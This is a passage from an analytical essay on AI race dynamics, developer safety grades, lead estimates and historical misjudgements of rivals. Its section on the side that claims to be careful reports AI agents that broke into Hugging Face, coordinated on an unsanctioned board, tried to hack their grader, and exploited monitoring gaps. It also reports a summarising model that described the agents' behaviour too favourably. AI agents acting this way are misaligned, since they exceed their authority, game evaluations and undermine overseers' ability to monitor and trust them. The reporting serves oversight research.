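The experiment is still evidence against assuming that a rival won't respond. In the illustration, relaxing safeguards stopped being worthwhile once it made a response more than one-sixth likely. Players' estimated reactions to an unsafe move, an increase of between 7 and 20 percentage points, include values below and above that threshold. Companies do watch one another. For example, OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators more access, though matching an easy promise is a different decision from dropping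 a safeguard.

### When relaxing lowers risk

A careful developer can lower total risk by relaxing its safeguards if doing so greatly improves its chance of winning, its rival is much more dangerous, and the rival doesn't respond. The table keeps the careful side's figures from the illustration and varies the rival's risk. The last column assumes that relaxing safeguards would raise the careful side's chance of winning to 70%, and that a response from the rival would return that chance to 40% and add five points to the rival's risk.

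| Rival's risk | Chance of winning needed if the rival doesn't respond | Highest chance of a response at which relaxing still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Impossible | Never helps |
| 15% | More than 80% | Never helps |
| 20% | More than 60% | 17% |
| 40% | More than 47% | 58% |
| 80% | More than 43% | 79% |

If the rival is only slightly more dangerous than the careful side would be after relaxing its safeguards, relaxing wouldn't lower total risk even if it guaranteed victory. If the rival is extremely dangerous, a small gain in the chance of winning can justify relaxing, even at a substantial risk of provoking the rival. This is the strongest version of the case for keeping up, and it depends almost entirely on whether the rival is that dangerous. It still assumes that the loser's system does no harm.

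A developer could try to avoid a response from rivals by relaxing its safeguards in secret, but then nobody outside the company could check its reasoning. OpenAI's competitor clause rules out secrecy by requiring public notice, so a developer that follows the clause should expect its rivals to take the change into account.

Each side can also believe that it is the more careful one. Suppose each actually has a 5% risk but thinks the other's is 20%. Each relaxes its safeguards, raising its own risk to 10%, because it expects to win 70% of the time if it does. They can't both win 70% of the time, and if they are evenly matched, each still wins half the time. Total risk has doubled from 5% to 10%, and each side can cite the other's weaker safeguards as proof that it was right about the other.

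## How careful rivals are and how large the lead is

Neither side in that example had looked inside the other's company. Real developers and governments have better evidence, although most of it is about American companies.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute made the broadest recent comparison. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities and how they treat whistleblowers. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The table gives the overall grades and those for three of the six areas.

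| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.AI | China | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D− | F | D |
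| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 points and the three Chinese ones about 0.7, which gives some support to the view that Chinese developers are less careful. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between those averages. A government that trusted companies because they were American would trust xAI, which scored below Z.AI and Alibaba. Z.AI and Alibaba also got better grades than Meta for limiting current harms.

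The reviewers could judge only what companies publish or disclose. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.AI answered the institute's survey, and none has published a safety framework. A company that tests its models well but doesn't disclose it would get low marks. The index also leaves out Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December. The break-even condition for relaxing safeguards in a race requires a probability of disaster, and nobody knows how to derive one from a D−.

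Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company is careful either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

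### What testers have measured in Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, directly tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. The model would help develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, and harder to hijack when used as an agent, through instructions that an attacker had planted in the material it read. In an earlier test, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than leading American ones.

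Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it has a reason to look for faults in Chinese models. But anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests.

The refusal results matter less than they seem to, because someone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals. The decision to publish the weights probably matters more. CAISI found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The government testers judged that it could autonomously attack small, poorly defended companies if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

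Chinese companies aren't the only ones that publish weights. Amazon did so with its Ergo model on 1 December, as Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

All of this concerns misuse. For loss of control, the important facts are whether Moonshot seals its test environments and whether DeepSeek monitors what its agents do inside the company, and outsiders have published almost nothing about either. METR's list of its work up to November 2026 includes reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI but none of a Chinese developer. The belief that Chinese companies are careless about loss of control is therefore mostly an assumption, though it may well be right, since a company without a framework has probably planned less.

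### Chinese rules and frameworks

China's government is stricter than the American one in some ways. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. No American law requires approval of this kind. Under the technical standard for the Chinese assessments, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse.

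But the Chinese tests mainly cover forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, where a loss of control could begin. A national framework from September 2025 names loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as risks, but companies don't have to follow it.

Some Chinese organisations have gone further. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with Concordia AI that sets "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Z.AI also helped write Concordia's November 2026 industry proposal for open-weight models, though the proposal doesn't commit Z.AI to anything. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought all three Chinese companies' grades owed more to national regulation than to their own efforts, and described leaving existential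 safety to the government as "complete passivity".

### The record of the side that claims to be careful

Anyone who wants looser rules for a trusted side also has to show that it deserves the trust. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a month after the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's index. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei says that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

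OpenAI deserves some credit for letting METR investigate, but it limited METR to one week of activity and an agreed list of questions. METR's staff couldn't query the model behind most of the attack. To read the huge volume of transcripts, they had to rely on another OpenAI model, which had played a small part in the incident and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too favourably.

OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps as well. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, looked for ways an agent could escape notice. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. Monitors could therefore have seen most random misbehavior, but an agent that wanted to hide would have looked for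 the traffic they didn't cover.

The researchers also found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitors. Another weakness might have let OpenAI's coding agents act with all the permissions of the person running them. The researchers didn't accuse any agent of doing either. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the summary released to the public.

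A METR researcher had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. METR (2026) reports that he found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model. He tested only part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. Amodei also admits that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though he says they were less severe. An executive gains little by volunteering this, so the admission is fairly good evidence that such incidents happened. His judgement that they were less severe deserves more scrutiny.

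80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a wider assessment that Meta and Google DeepMind joined alongside those two companies. It covered the agents that all four were using internally in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The Future of Life Institute says that the same four companies have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

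These companies' record makes it hard to argue that a developer is safe because it is American or because it publishes a great deal about safety. But it would be unfair to call them worse than Chinese companies on this evidence, because they let outsiders look and DeepSeek may have had similar incidents without telling anyone.

A developer that overrates its own safety will also be too quick to relax its standards. In the earlier race illustration, a careful developer thought its risk was 5% and its rival's was 20%, and relaxing added 5 points to its own risk. Relaxing was worthwhile only if the developer then had more than a 60% chance of winning. If its real risk before relaxing had been 10%, it would have needed more than an 80% chance.

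### How far ahead the leaders are

In one of the latest estimates of the lead, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. A lead measured just before a rival's release can therefore look much longer than one measured just after it.

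Other researchers have measured other abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cybersecurity skills from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an estimate by Mozilla, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

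| Estimate | Date | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, via The Decoder | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

Bauschard asks which capabilities people mean when they talk about a lead, and the figure here is three months or seven depending on the answer. The British institute's range also depends on the capability tested. Open models were about four months behind on 70 fairly narrow tasks, but about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios.

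The gap seems to be closing, because the institute's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But rates like these seldom hold for long. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy.

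These estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with models that companies keep closed, so they measure the American lead over China only indirectly. The comparison is a reasonable substitute because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It could understate the lead if American companies reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, or overstate it if a Chinese company has a better model that it hasn't published.

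Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts the American lead as a limit on how far democracies can slow down. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months and that the leading American companies are a few months apart. The top of his range is well above every measurement in the table. He may be allowing for unreleased models, or for times when the lead was longer.

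American companies sometimes have hardly any lead over one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October, and that Google's latest model had tied with another of Anthropic's. If Anthropic stops for six weeks in a race that close, it may well lose its place. But OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China, so a company that cites China as its reason for not pausing alone has to explain why the other American companies couldn't hold the lead without it.

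### What a delay costs

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, even though six weeks is nearly half of Raschka's 93 days. He and his colleagues think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

Waiting periods delay progress more, because they slow the research itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those last figures assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

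The table compares these delays with the shortest and longest measured leads. It assumes the worst case for the leader, in which its rivals lose no time.

| Measure | Median postponement | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | 15% | 7% |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 66% | 31% |

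Even in the worst case, Anthropic's delay would use up almost none of the US lead. But if the lead is short, the longer waiting period could use up most of it. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies slow down when American ones do, which suggests that the real loss would be smaller, though probably not zero.

These estimates are all medians from wide ranges, and they come from people who want a pause and think Anthropic has done too little. A low figure helps their case, because a delay that barely affects the race also gives society very little extra time. But if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its monitoring, its next model will be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The estimates also leave out the business Anthropic could lose if customers who need the best model in January switch to OpenAI and stay there.

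### Why people misjudge their rivals

OpenAI learned of some gaps in its own monitoring only after two outside researchers spent three weeks with its code, documents and staff. A competitor sees much less than those researchers did, and American officials judging a laboratory in Hangzhou have even less information.

The people making these judgements often benefit from a particular answer, too. A company that finds its safeguards expensive would like to hear that its rivals are careless, and a government that dislikes regulation would like to hear that the race is close. Two cases from the last century show how such judgements can go wrong when the stakes are high.

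The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. But by early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time for the war, and the German effort remained a modest research programme. Allied investigators didn't find convincing evidence of this until November 1944, in the papers of a German physicist in Strasbourg, by which time the Americans had spent more than two years racing a country that had largely given up.

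The discovery changed very little. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, and he seems to have been the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the surrender. Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, and the most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

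The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, though historians still argue about how good a reason it was. Rotblat and many others had joined for a different reason. Nobody had decided at the start what evidence about Germany would end the project, so when the evidence came, the people in charge could switch to another justification. A developer that relaxes a safeguard because of a rival could likewise find a new reason to keep it relaxed after the rival falls behind.

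In the second case, the threat was mostly imaginary. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Over the next year, American intelligence estimated that it might have 500 such missiles within a few years. Politicians called the expected shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, satellite photographs led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was probably too high, and the United States already had more.

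The Air Force, which wanted money for missiles and bombers, had given the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, had given much lower ones. Nikita Khrushchev made things worse by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, and a rival that believes their claims may conclude that it has no time for safeguards.

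The United States continued its build-up even after learning that the Soviet missile lead was imaginary, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for how far behind he was. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had thus helped to cause a crisis that brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

Governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years. Past mistakes are a reason to give more weight to evidence from people who had nothing to gain by it, or who would have preferred a different answer. But because the mistakes went both ways, they don't show that Chinese developers are more careful than Americans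 think, or further behind.

Even if each developer judges its rivals fairly reliably, the chance that at least one makes a mistake grows with the number of developers. Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is reckless enough to justify relaxing their own safeguards. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them relaxes by mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In practice, they read the same reports and hear the same rumours, so they are more likely to be wrong together. But a single mistake may lead the other four to relax too, because they will then have a rival whose safeguards really are weaker.
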